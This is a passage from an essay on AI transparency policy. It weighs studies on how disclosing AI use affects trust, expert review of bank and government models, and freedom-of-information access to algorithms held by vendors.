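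Trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the use of AI. Whether this is a reason to disclose first depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure lowers students' trust in a professor by 16% and exposure would lower it by 24%, keeping quiet preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is more than two in three. A professor who cares only about trust will often say nothing, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

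These experiments are mostly about people who hand their own work to a machine. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), found that disclosing AI use made someone's work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. A bank's customers already expect it to use software, so they may not react the same way when it explains its credit model. The loss of trust may also shrink as using AI becomes normal.

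Trust is a poor measure of whether a disclosure has worked. If a hiring tool rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, an honest account should make applicants trust it less. A useful disclosure would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so an experiment that averaged the two might find no effect. What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

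A small study of news readers shows that trust can be a misleading measure of whether disclosure is useful. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people articles written with the help of AI. Some articles had a detailed note about how journalists had used it, some had a one-line note and some had none. The detailed notes lowered readers' trust and made them less willing to subscribe, while the one-line notes did neither. But readers who saw either kind of note checked the articles' sources more often, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Checking sources is sensible for a reader who wants to know whether an article is accurate, even if a publisher might regard the overall result as a failure. Readers said they checked mainly because the topic interested them.

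Better tests would measure whether disclosure helps people catch errors, appeal successfully or avoid a bad product. By that standard, the apartment experiments matter more than the surveys of trust. They are evidence against showing everyone a model's workings by default, but not against telling people that a system is in use, what it is for and how often it is wrong.

### Readers with more time and skill

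Most people will never read a model's code, but they can benefit when somebody else does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, could see how much the model added to an apartment's price for a bathroom. That number distracted members of the public, but the researchers used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. They note that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a hidden model.

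Other specialists have done the same with systems that affect people's lives, such as the expert who found the hidden function in New York's DNA software and the researchers who studied the city's hiring audits. Experts can still learn from code when they disagree about what it does, as they did with Reddit's, because they can run it and find out if they have enough of it.

Banks already employ people to examine their models. According to O'Shaughnessy, guidance from US financial regulators recommends that banks have their models challenged by people who are independent of the developers, skilled enough to find faults and influential enough to get them fixed. These reviewers need detailed records of the data, assumptions and design choices, which would be useless to most customers. Banks don't have to show outsiders any of this, so customers are protected only to the extent that the bank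 and its supervisors do their jobs.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that experts and regulators alone are not enough. It acknowledges that many scholars think public disclosure of algorithms is naive because the systems are so complex. But America's Freedom of Information Act was designed largely by and for journalists, who were expected to find and report what mattered in government records. The public could then take part in decisions that regulators and technical experts would otherwise make without them, such as whether the police should use a system at all. Residents can have a view on that without understanding neural networks, as long as they know that the police are considering one, what they want it for and how often it flags the wrong person.

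Journalists may find it hard to get even that much. The Act covers records that a government agency controls, but the company that licenses the software often controls the code. One study cited in the essay found that nearly half of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The essay therefore proposes that agencies make data-sharing a condition of their contracts, since vendors have the most reason to agree when they are trying to win the business.
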